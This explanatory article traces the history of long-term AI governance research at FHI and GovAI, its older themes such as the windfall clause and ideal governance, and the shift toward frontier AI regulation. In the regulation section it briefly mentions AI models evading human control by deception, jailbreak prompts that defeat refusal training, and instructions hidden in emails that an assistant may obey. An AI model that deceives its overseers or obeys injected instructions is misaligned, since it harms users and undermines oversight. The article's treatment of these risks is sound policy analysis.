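# Long-term AI governance themes set aside during the rise of frontier AI regulation, and which of them returned

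## What was long-term AI governance, and what is frontier AI regulation?

Long-term AI governance is research on norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI, chosen for their effect on humanity's long-run future. It took shape as a field between about 2014 and 2018, mainly at Oxford. Researchers asked who should receive the profits if AI comes to do most of the world's work, whether one firm or state could use it to dominate everybody else, and what institutions people would build for it if they could agree. Frontier AI regulation, a later and narrower project, applies rules such as reporting duties, risk assessment and safety standards to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Several people worked first on long-term governance and then on frontier regulation.

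### The Oxford institutes and the people who paid for them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with funding for three years. Sandberg (2024) tells its history as an insider in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about AI vastly better than people at all important tasks.

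FHI's practice was to find a neglected topic, show that research could make progress on it, attract people to it, and then move on to another. So when FHI stopped working on a theme, that didn't necessarily mean anyone had given up on it.

AI governance was one of the topics FHI let go. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which dates its founding to 2018, succeeded both groups. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe counted almost a dozen people in the group. GovAI later became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become an independent non-profit. Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty's administration.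 The same faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The money came increasingly from people who shared the researchers' premises. Until 2016, FHI was funded mostly by grants from Oxford's Martin School. After that, its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who think the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though hiring limits left a large part of the second grant unspent. GovAI's funders came from the same circle. According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than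 $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

GovAI's researchers did talk to governments. An early version of its website, which GovAI has kept, lists events with the European Commission, the UK House of Lords and the US Congress, among others. But funders of this kind let researchers work for years on a question no official had asked.

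### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) was the first full survey of the field. Version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018 and followed a first draft in July 2017. Dafoe said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. He focused on extreme risks because they are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to address them. He added that this focus did not commit him to thinking such risks probable.

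The agenda concerns advanced AI, especially transformative AI, which usually means AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe set the bar somewhat lower, at radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, arguing that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people either.

Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters. The *technical landscape* covers what AI systems could become able to do, how soon, how to measure and forecast their progress, and how hard it is to make them safe. *AI politics* covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers will pursue their own interests. Its topics range from surveillance and unemployment at home to trade and military rivalry abroad, and include the agenda's questions about races. *Ideal governance* covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough.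 Dafoe compares the research to planning a new city. The planners have to know the price and strength of steel, what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how their rivalry could leave all of them worse off. They also need some idea of what the best city would look like.

The scheme varied. In the abstract of Dafoe's January 2018 talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the cluster on what to build was still called "AI governance". Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, also gave policy its own heading, for the work of turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. Frontier AI regulation fits most naturally under that heading.

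To explain the urgency, Dafoe asks the reader to suppose that in a year a leading AI laboratory sees profound progress on the horizon. The lab concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic domains such as lie detection, social network manipulation, cyber-operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering, science and potentially AI research. In this scenario, nobody knows which capabilities will come first, how several small advances might combine, how to build the systems safely, or which deployment plan would turn out well for the world. Dafoe calls it "urgent, though not implausible". He defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for such a situation and for all the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

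What could go wrong? He names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- *Robust totalitarianism.* Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from publics to leaders, and make it very hard to move it back.
- *Great-power war.* AI could offer such an advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power so fast, that a state starts a preventive war; it could also speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
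- *Misaligned systems.* Someone could build broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, with extinction as one possible result. Dafoe thinks this much likelier if labs and countries are racing, since safety work takes time and resources.
- *Value erosion from competition.* Even if humanity escapes the other dangers, each actor may have to keep giving up what it ultimately cares about in order to stay competitive.

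Of these four risks, only misalignment involves an AI system with the wrong goals, while totalitarianism, war and value erosion could all happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concludes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. That is a very strong claim, even with the hedge, and the agenda mostly lists questions rather than defending it. It does explain why the field cared so much about institutions and, at first, so little about testing particular models.

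The word "long-term" can mislead here. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that extreme risks could arise from the AI of 2018 even if technical progress stopped and people only added data, sensors and computing power. One of his examples was that better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data might undermine nuclear stability by revealing most of the submarines that states rely on to retaliate after an attack.

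### The older themes

Some of the field's themes appear in the agenda, and others developed alongside it. All of them assume AI far more capable than that of 2018, and several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

*Disentanglement research* is work that turns confused, under-defined questions into ones that ordinary research can answer. Carrick Flynn of FHI introduced the term in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, where he argued that a shortage of such work was holding the field back.

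A *windfall clause* is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) as a form of *benefit sharing*, meaning any arrangement that spreads the gains from AI to people or countries that do not own it.

*Ideal governance* is the study of which institutions people would choose for advanced AI if they could cooperate well enough to build them. Unlike most policy research, it starts with the goal and leaves how to reach it for later.

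A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology or other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could then establish a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

A *race model* is a formal model in which competitors trade safety for speed to be first with a powerful technology. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known early example at FHI to study what happens when the winner takes all.

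*Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors, without any single accident or misuse. Dafoe developed the idea with Remco Zwetsloot. It is most relevant to whether rules for individual developers can be enough.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that occurs when AI improves AI. *Post-AGI governance*, a related theme, is the study of how political and economic institutions should function once AI can do most human work.

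### Frontier AI regulation

Frontier AI regulation got its name and shape from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). Its twenty-four authors came from GovAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and think tanks, and a law firm. They noted that not every author endorsed every claim. Two of the first six authors, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, had worked with Dafoe on the windfall clause and were now at OpenAI.

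Their subject is the foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They call it a frontier AI model if it is highly capable and *could* have dangerous enough capabilities to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive tailored disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The word "could" matters because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think the models of mid-2023 had reached that threshold, but they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation might. They suggested training computation as a first way to identify candidates, with a figure of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which perhaps no model had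 reached. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a statute.

Why would ordinary regulation not do? Anderljung and colleagues point to three features of these models.

Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as models grow, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly, though this is disputed. Users also find new abilities after release, sometimes just by telling a model to reason step by step.

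Making a deployed model safe is difficult. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that defeat the training. An attacker can even hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may obey them.

Models can also spread if developers publish them, rivals reproduce them, or thieves steal them. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on public websites within a week. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one.

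Together these features tell against the usual approach of regulating AI by where people use it, in hospitals, say, or by the police. By the time a dangerous model reaches a regulated sector, criminals may have it as well. The authors therefore want regulation to start with the developer, before release, and they propose three building blocks for it:

- *Standards.* Governments, developers, academics and consumer representatives would work out what safe development requires and keep revising it. The authors' opening list has developers assess risks before deployment, bring in outside experts, let the results decide whether and how to release a model, and watch for new information afterwards.
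- *Visibility.* Regulators would learn what developers are doing through disclosure and reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Compliance.* Options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine offenders, to a licence for deploying a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

Licensing is the most drastic of these options. A licence to deploy a system would resemble new drug approval, and a licence to develop one would resemble the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. The authors think licences are warranted only for the riskiest activities and may be excessive for the systems of 2023. They also warn that regulation can entrench the largest firms and that regulators who lack expertise may come under the industry's influence.

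This proposal is about misuse and accidents. It covers Dafoe's worry about misaligned systems, under the evasion of human control, but mostly leaves out his worries about totalitarianism, war and competition. The paper calls frontier regulation one part of a broader portfolio, which should also address AI's benefits.

### Chronology, 2014–2023

- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2016:** Dafoe starts his research group at Yale. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an FHI report since 2013, appears in a journal.
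- **2017:** Dafoe starts the Governance of AI Program at FHI. In September, by the date in EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, Flynn publishes his post on careers.
- **August 2018:** Dafoe issues version 1.0 of the research agenda.
- **December 2019:** O'Keefe and colleagues propose the windfall clause.
- **2020:** Oxford's Philosophy Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising at FHI.
- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford. GovAI announces its relaunch as a non-profit on 29 October.
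- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- **Later in 2023:** The White House issues Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the British government publishes *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites both, next to the EU's AI Act.

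## What evidence shows that the older themes lost ground?

By the end of 2023, people who had once written about windfalls and ideal institutions were writing about licences and model evaluations. The older themes may have declined, which could mean several things. Researchers might have published fewer works on a theme. They might have published as many as before while the field grew, so that the theme's share shrank. Or officials and companies might have paid it less attention, regardless of what researchers did.

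Suppose a field publishes ten papers one year and sixty a few years later, with three on benefit sharing in each of those years. The number of papers on benefit sharing is unchanged, but their share has dropped from 30 to 5 per cent, and a newcomer would probably think that nobody cared about the subject any more. Neither figure measures whether ministers read the papers.

There is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that the older long-term themes became a smaller share of AI governance work. The evidence that researchers wrote less about them is weak. The themes probably did not lose influence over governments, mostly because they had little to begin with.

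### GovAI's publications

GovAI is a good test case because its researchers worked on both the windfall clause and *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its annual reports list publications by title, often with a short summary. The table below counts a report, paper or thesis under an older theme if its title or summary is mainly about sharing the gains from AI, long-run institutions and world order, or the economy under transformative AI. It excludes op-eds, blog posts and the separate lists of work by affiliates.

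| Subject | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the gains from AI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long-run institutions and world order | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The economy under transformative AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Older themes together | 4 of 13 | 2 of 17 | 5 of 24 |

Of the four titles in GovAI's annual report for 2019, one is the windfall clause and the other three concern institutions. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate a civilization governed as loosely as ours. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised with fragmented international governance of AI. O'Keefe looked for legal tools that would let people make agreements now that still work after a turbulent transition to transformative AI.

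The windfall clause paper also appears in GovAI's 2020 report, because GovAI listed it and four other papers twice, once when a conference accepted them and again when they came out. If we count each paper once, 2020 has only one new title on an older theme, a chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on what the prospect of superintelligence means for public policy.

The list in GovAI's report for 2021 is richer. It includes three papers co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, two on shared prosperity and the prospects of developing countries and one on growth and wages under transformative AI. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. In GovAI's *Emerging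 Institutions for AI Governance*, Dafoe and Alexis Carlier described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions that shape later decisions.

So GovAI's researchers were still working on the older themes in the year they left Oxford. The shares are 31, 12 and 21 per cent, but they are based on a handful of papers, and removing two from 2021 would bring that year down to about the level of 2020. Some of the choices about which papers to count are also debatable. GovAI's papers on cooperative AI, which deal with giving machines the skills to cooperate, could count as a response to Dafoe's worry about competition. Including them would raise the number of papers to three for 2020 and seven for 2021.

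The lists do show that the older themes were already a small part of GovAI's work in 2019. Its researchers wrote mostly about other subjects, such as American public opinion, China, technical standards, and whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Comparing the frontier years with Dafoe's research agenda, rather than with what his group published, therefore exaggerates the change.

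A change is easier to see in 2023. GovAI's overview of that year's research features the paper on frontier regulation, a report on whether to release highly capable models openly, a survey on safety practices at AI companies, and papers on computing power, including one on rules that would require providers to check who their customers are. None of these concerns windfalls, ideal institutions or world order. The closest item is the hiring of Sam Manning as GovAI's first staff researcher on labour automation, a topic it expected to become more important. But the overview is a selection of highlights, so it was likely to favour work that policymakers had taken up. It also contains no figure comparable to those for 2019 to 2021.

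GovAI had also grown, taking five fellows in the summer of 2019, twelve in 2022 and twenty-four in 2023. To keep its share, an older theme had to attract newcomers as fast as GovAI grew, and GovAI's highlights for 2023 show no sign that any did.

### Maas's literature review

No reliable count of the field's output by theme exists. GovAI's lists cover only one institution and overlap from year to year. The closest thing to a full count is *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI.

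Maas sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that prescribes policies. Most of the older themes appear, mainly in the first category. It covers models of technology races, including how competitors trade safety against performance and how the price of computing power affects what they spend on safety. It lists structural risk alongside accidents and misuse. It also covers studies of explosive economic growth and the dispute over "takeoff speeds", or whether AI will leap ahead suddenly or improve gradually. Ideal governance has a short heading with three lines under it, on what makes a governance regime good, how to weigh different good outcomes after transformative AI arrives, and what trade-offs the designers of international institutions face.

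The windfall clause is one entry in a list of ways for AI companies to cooperate, after a promise to assist a rival and before agreements to monitor one another.

The part on concrete proposals is very different. Maas includes headings for pauses, licensing, safety practices at AI labs, controls on computing power and data, new domestic agencies, research consortia, treaties and international organisations. He has none for sharing profits, though one proposal with "shared prosperity" in its name appears among the international research projects. Long-run institutions are better represented, because several proposals concern world bodies with real power, including a joint international project that would hold a monopoly on hazardous AI development. On the whole, though, researchers had turned few of the older themes into proposals an official could adopt.

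Maas's review lists old and new works together, so an entry doesn't show that anyone was still working on the subject in 2023. There is other evidence of continued work on two themes. Researchers published new race models between 2021 and 2023, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote an essay on ideal governance in 2022. Gaps in the review are also weak evidence, because Maas estimates that he captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of these questions and notes that a significant part of the field's key work is unpublished.

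### Two surveys, before and after ChatGPT

In October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Räuker and Aird ran the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project. Räuker and Aird believed that a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back. They wrote to 229 people they had reason to think knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied.

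The survey asked each respondent for a "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get good outcomes that last. It also asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. An example from global health is developing better and cheaper malaria vaccines. The survey also asked about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when respondents expected transformative AI.

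Rethink Priorities gives a summary of the results to people who request it and expects them to follow a sharing policy, so the public post describes the questions but not the answers. The post therefore can't show which goals were popular, but it does show that in late 2022 the field's largest funder was still paying to find out what the field should aim at, and that more than a hundred people were willing to help.

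A member of the team later commented under the post that ChatGPT and other events had greatly changed the work to be done. Several policy windows (limited periods in which officials will adopt proposals they would otherwise ignore) had opened, and readers might now feel that the report had "some odd omissions". The comment is evidence that new goals had become important, but not that any of the report's 53 goals had become less important. The same person still thought the report was a good second-level introduction to the field.

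*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, about half of them from those companies. They rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Five practices typical of the list each won agreement from 98 per cent of respondents: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people use powerful models, and hiring external red teams to attack a model and find its weaknesses. Even the least popular statement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, averaged 0.4. Respondents from the companies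 gave higher average ratings (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) and academia (1.16).

This agreement is probably a little overstated. Schuett and colleagues say they probably favoured experts they already knew, and they suspect their abstract wording made it easier to agree.

None of the 50 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues concerns sharing profits or the institutions humanity might want in the long run. The survey's question partly explains this, since no company can build a world order by itself. But it doesn't explain the absence of the windfall clause, which a single firm can adopt, especially since some of the statements came from proposals in the literature. A short survey could not cover everything, but this one included avoiding hype and background checks on directors. Some respondents also knew the older work well, including Dafoe, who co-wrote the windfall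 proposal, and Shulman, who co-wrote the early race model.

When Schuett and colleagues asked respondents to name missing practices, they received another 50 suggestions, a few of which revived the older themes. To counter races, two people wanted a merge-and-assist clause, under which a lab stops competing with a rival that is close to AGI and helps it instead. Several people wanted labs to balance profit against the good of society, for instance by adopting governance structures that permit the trade-off or by taking steps to avoid being sued for making it. One respondent wanted labs to report how far their models can automate AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would start. Another wanted labs to write plans for what they would do with an AGI. The published list of suggestions includes no rule about who should receive the profits.

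The questions in the two surveys differ. In the autumn of 2022, researchers were asking what plan might get humanity through the arrival of transformative AI, and half a year later they were asking which procedures a few companies should follow. This change is consistent with a shift of attention, but two surveys are weak evidence about a whole field. They also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because different people answered different questions.

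### Influence on policy

Work on frontier models reached governments quickly. According to GovAI's annual report, expert witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to the US House and Senate. GovAI's report on open release came up in the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the US government began to explore customer checks for providers of computing power. GovAI also wrote memos for British officials and seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Annual reports emphasise an organisation's successes, but even allowing for that, this is far more contact with lawmakers than GovAI could report a few years before.

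The earlier reports show little sign that the older themes had comparable influence on government to lose. GovAI records that its people testified to Congress in 2019 about AI development in China. The group's formal submissions of 2019 and 2020 went to the US government on technical standards and to the European Commission on its AI strategy. The windfall clause had its clearest success outside government: GovAI credits it with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. GovAI reported in 2021 that the work on cooperative AI had led to a $15 million foundation for further research. None of this was law or close to becoming law. The older themes had about as little influence on government as before, while work on frontier models gained much more.

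Economics is a partial exception. In 2023 Korinek gave evidence to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on how advanced AI would affect the labour market, a subject much closer to the old question of who gains from AI than to model licensing.

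## What was disentanglement research, and why did the field stop waiting for it?

The older themes had so little influence on governments partly because many of the people who worked on them thought it was too early to recommend much. Carrick Flynn argued for holding back in September 2017, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year, so he had met many talented people who wanted to work on AI policy. In the post he told most of them that they couldn't yet contribute directly.

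### Why Flynn thought policy had to wait

Flynn argued that a good strategy for advanced AI depends on large questions that nobody has defined properly, such as whether it would be better for one actor to lead in AI or several, what drives arms races and could slow them, and how openly researchers should publish. These questions lie outside most existing disciplines, so a lawyer or an economist can't pick one up and start work. Disentanglement research is the work of first finding out exactly what the question is. In the version of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the forum LessWrong, he described it as untangling knots in an enormous ball of fuzz.

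He thought very few people could do disentanglement research. He had tried and failed himself, and had watched cleverer people struggle. It seemed to him to be a separate aptitude, which people could show only by having already done such work well. His model was Bostrom, whose writing he could admire without knowing how to produce anything similar.

Flynn saw most concrete policy work as on hold until such people made progress. He didn't know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI lab, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He thought mistakes would be hard to undo, since it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you have just lobbied for. He also didn't trust ordinary political instincts, because thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that openness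 and antitrust law might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good, though none of them held these views firmly. He reported a wide consensus that it was better not to act prematurely.

Flynn made a few exceptions. He was already willing to advise governments to fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he also suggested joint research projects between governments, based in fairly neutral countries and open to any member. But Miles Brundage, who read a draft, pointed out that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue, and that governments could instead subsidise developers who let inspectors in.

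Flynn advised everyone else to prepare by studying, building careers and getting into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act at short notice once the direction was clear. He expected the time for action might be very short when it came.

Even if Flynn was right that the questions were tangled and that few people could untangle them, the field should wait only if untangling would eventually produce answers policymakers could use, and if not too much would happen in the meantime. Flynn said he strongly believed the first condition would hold. He said much less about the second, beyond warning that AI might develop before the field was ready.

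### An example: should AI research be open?

People were already arguing about openness, one of the tangled questions on Flynn's list. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a year of debate after OpenAI was announced, in which many people feared that the power to create AGI and choose its values would end up concentrated. The debate was hard to settle as a yes-or-no question because people on the two sides often had different things in mind.

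Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, split the question by what a developer is open about: its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. There's no reason to expect the same answer for all six. Bostrom judged that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that its effects in the medium and long term were complex.

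There is also a question of value that data can't settle, which is whether we want what is best for people alive today or count everyone's well-being equally, whenever they live. A seventy-year-old may gain a great deal if AI brings new medicines ten years sooner, but for people living centuries from now, those ten years matter very little compared with whether civilisation survives.

Dividing the question this way makes some parts fairly easy to answer. Bostrom found openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good by both standards. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities is more worrying, because it could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. If the leading lab is twelve months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe, it can do the safety work and still finish first. But if publishing its code shrinks its lead to three months,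 a competitor could overtake it while it does that work.

The remaining work is much more like ordinary research, which is what Flynn hoped disentanglement would achieve. An economist can study how quickly rivals copy published results, and an engineer can estimate how long a safety measure takes.

But the example is also a reason not to wait, because it suggests that you can sometimes make a sensible recommendation about one part of a question before the rest is disentangled. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and it left many questions open. It still suggested that governments would take much less risk by encouraging labs to share safety techniques than by making them publish source code.

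### What readers objected to

Several readers couldn't tell what Flynn wanted them to do, and Sharkey remarked that the concept seemed to need disentangling itself. One reader searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for "disentanglement" and found nothing, because Flynn had only just invented the term. The reader asked for three examples and a list of open questions, which was a reasonable request.

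The post's one good example was in an endnote by Ben Garfinkel. He wanted a taxonomy of the ways AI might develop, from steady piecemeal improvement to a sudden jump, so that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. When someone asked which disciplines came closest, Flynn suggested very good analytic philosophy and the work of mathematicians and theoretical physicists. He also named Thomas Schelling on nuclear security and Ronald Coase in economics. The list is impressive, but it doesn't describe a method and is little help to a student deciding whether to try. In June 2019 another forum user was still asking how to define the term.

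Another complaint was that theory was the wrong tool. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and universities, which one commenter thought were best understood from the bottom up. He had experience of the medical establishment, and thought someone with years in that field could refute in minutes any neat hypotheses that ten smart effective altruists drew up about it. He wanted people to work inside the relevant institutions, even on less important issues, to learn how they behave. This seems right for predicting how a ministry would react to a proposal. It is less convincing for Garfinkel's question, because nobody has experience of a world with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

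The objection that has held up best came from a commenter called klevanoff, who questioned the consensus against acting early. klevanoff argued that if careful people make no recommendations, governments will take advice from others, who then gain reputation and contacts and become harder to dislodge. China had just published a national AI strategy, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. klevanoff also argued that publishing an idea lets critics improve it, and that a reversible mistake does less harm if made early. Another reader doubted that the bottleneck would ever be resolved, and thought it might be better to start, see what happened and adjust.

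Flynn had described his views as a best guess that might well change, and the post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". He doesn't appear to have explained the label in public. He didn't reply to a reader who asked for an update after three years, and he gives no date or reason in the comments listed on his forum profile (carrickflynn). He later took a job at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, but that is as consistent with his original advice to build a career as with a change of mind.

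### The answers that did not come

If Flynn's plan was working, the field should have known more about what to aim for after a few years. Luke Muehlhauser was well placed to judge because he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and had commented on a draft of Flynn's post. He published a public overview of that grantmaking in 2020 and a franker account for effective altruists in July 2021. His programme had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good ways to spend its money.

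Muehlhauser's main difficulty was a lack of what he called strategic clarity. He wanted intermediate goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, but for many candidates he couldn't tell whether success would help or do harm. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with veterans of the field, who agreed on very little, not even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, though perhaps only because there were now more veterans.

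Two of his other problems made this one worse. Few people shared his programme's longtermist outlook, and it was hard to design strategy research that people without that outlook could do for him, so he couldn't simply hire more researchers. Flynn had expected a little disentangling to create work for dozens or hundreds of others, but by Muehlhauser's account this had not happened on nearly the scale required.

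Some research had helped a little. Muehlhauser's examples were studies of AI timelines and of how performance improves with scale, CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson's book is the sort of speculative work Flynn had in mind, but much of the rest was empirical or technical, and people could do it without first settling the overall strategy. This counts against Flynn's order of work, in which conceptual clarity came before more ordinary research.

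Muehlhauser's advice on careers was nonetheless close to Flynn's. He told people to build credibility over many years so they would be in place for an "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. He also accepted something like the commenter's point about institutions, saying that people who wanted to work on strategic clarity should usually first get experience in a government or a leading AI lab, ideally both.

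One reader disputed that people had tried very hard, saying he had seen almost no basic exercises, such as listing plausible intermediate goals or working through scenarios. Räuker and Aird's survey did some of this the following year.

The field stopped waiting without anyone announcing it. By July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues were proposing rules for frontier models without precisely defining the term, and they expected the standards to keep changing. This was much closer to starting and adjusting than to Flynn's plan to wait for a clear picture. His advice to prepare proved more useful than his advice to wait, because GovAI had people it could send to governments when they became interested.

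### The search for concepts, revived

The old complaint has since come back from outside effective altruism. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the central problem of AI governance is a lack of frameworks for thinking about it. His first example is the phrase "AI safety", which can mean getting systems to pursue the intended goals, testing models for dangerous capabilities, making deployed systems reliable, or designing institutions to govern them. He says people at summits use the same words for different problems and talk past one another.

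Wallsten's precedent is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that became an independent non-profit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, RAND and affiliated researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. One of their ideas was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that has it gives its enemy less reason to strike first, so planners can use the concept to judge which weapons make a crisis safer. Wallsten thinks AI governance has no comparable set of ideas.

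This is a little too strong, since structural risk and decisive strategic advantage are concepts of this kind, and Wallsten discusses formal models of AI races. He is more persuasive in his narrower complaint that such models have little connection to evidence and that policymakers don't share a language based on them.

Wallsten proposes an independent institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. Funders would give it an irrevocable endowment so they couldn't steer the research, and it would be located away from political capitals. The scholars would study the incentives of companies and states, so they wouldn't need access to companies' models. Among other things, they would ask when international coordination improves outcomes, whether partial verification can support a partial agreement, and which risks no rule for developers can prevent.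 They would also build models of competition and check every year whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them.

Most of this resembles Flynn's view, including the admiration for Schelling, one of RAND's theorists. But Wallsten starts from different premises. He says his nuclear analogy doesn't imply a risk of extinction, and he leaves open whether AI development needs governing at all. He also relies less on finding another Bostrom, and wants an institution that can keep outstanding scholars from several disciplines on the problem for a decade or more. Even so, he warns that clever people without a clear objective tend to work on interesting questions rather than important ones. Nuclear strategists wanted to minimise the chance of catastrophic war, and he sees no equivalent goal in AI governance. A theory of victory, of the kind Räuker and Aird asked about, is an attempt to supply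 such an objective.

RAND is also a mixed precedent, as Wallsten acknowledges. Its analysts assumed that people behave rationally and predictably, an assumption that contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam. Their game theory mostly dealt with two players, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. Nobody knows whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

Timing also remains a problem. Wallsten fears that premature rules could push investment and talent in the wrong direction, which is close to Flynn's worry about laws that are hard to reverse. But he also cites work by the political economist Steven Callander, who treats the regulation of a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act while the industry gains the political power to shape the rules in its own favour. The longer policymakers spend learning, the less chance they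 have to intervene effectively. This is a more formal version of klevanoff's objection, and it applies to Wallsten's institute if governments use its research as a reason to delay. The nuclear case doesn't justify delay, since the United States had to make decisions about its weapons while RAND was still working out how to think about them.

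## How would a windfall clause share the profits of advanced AI?

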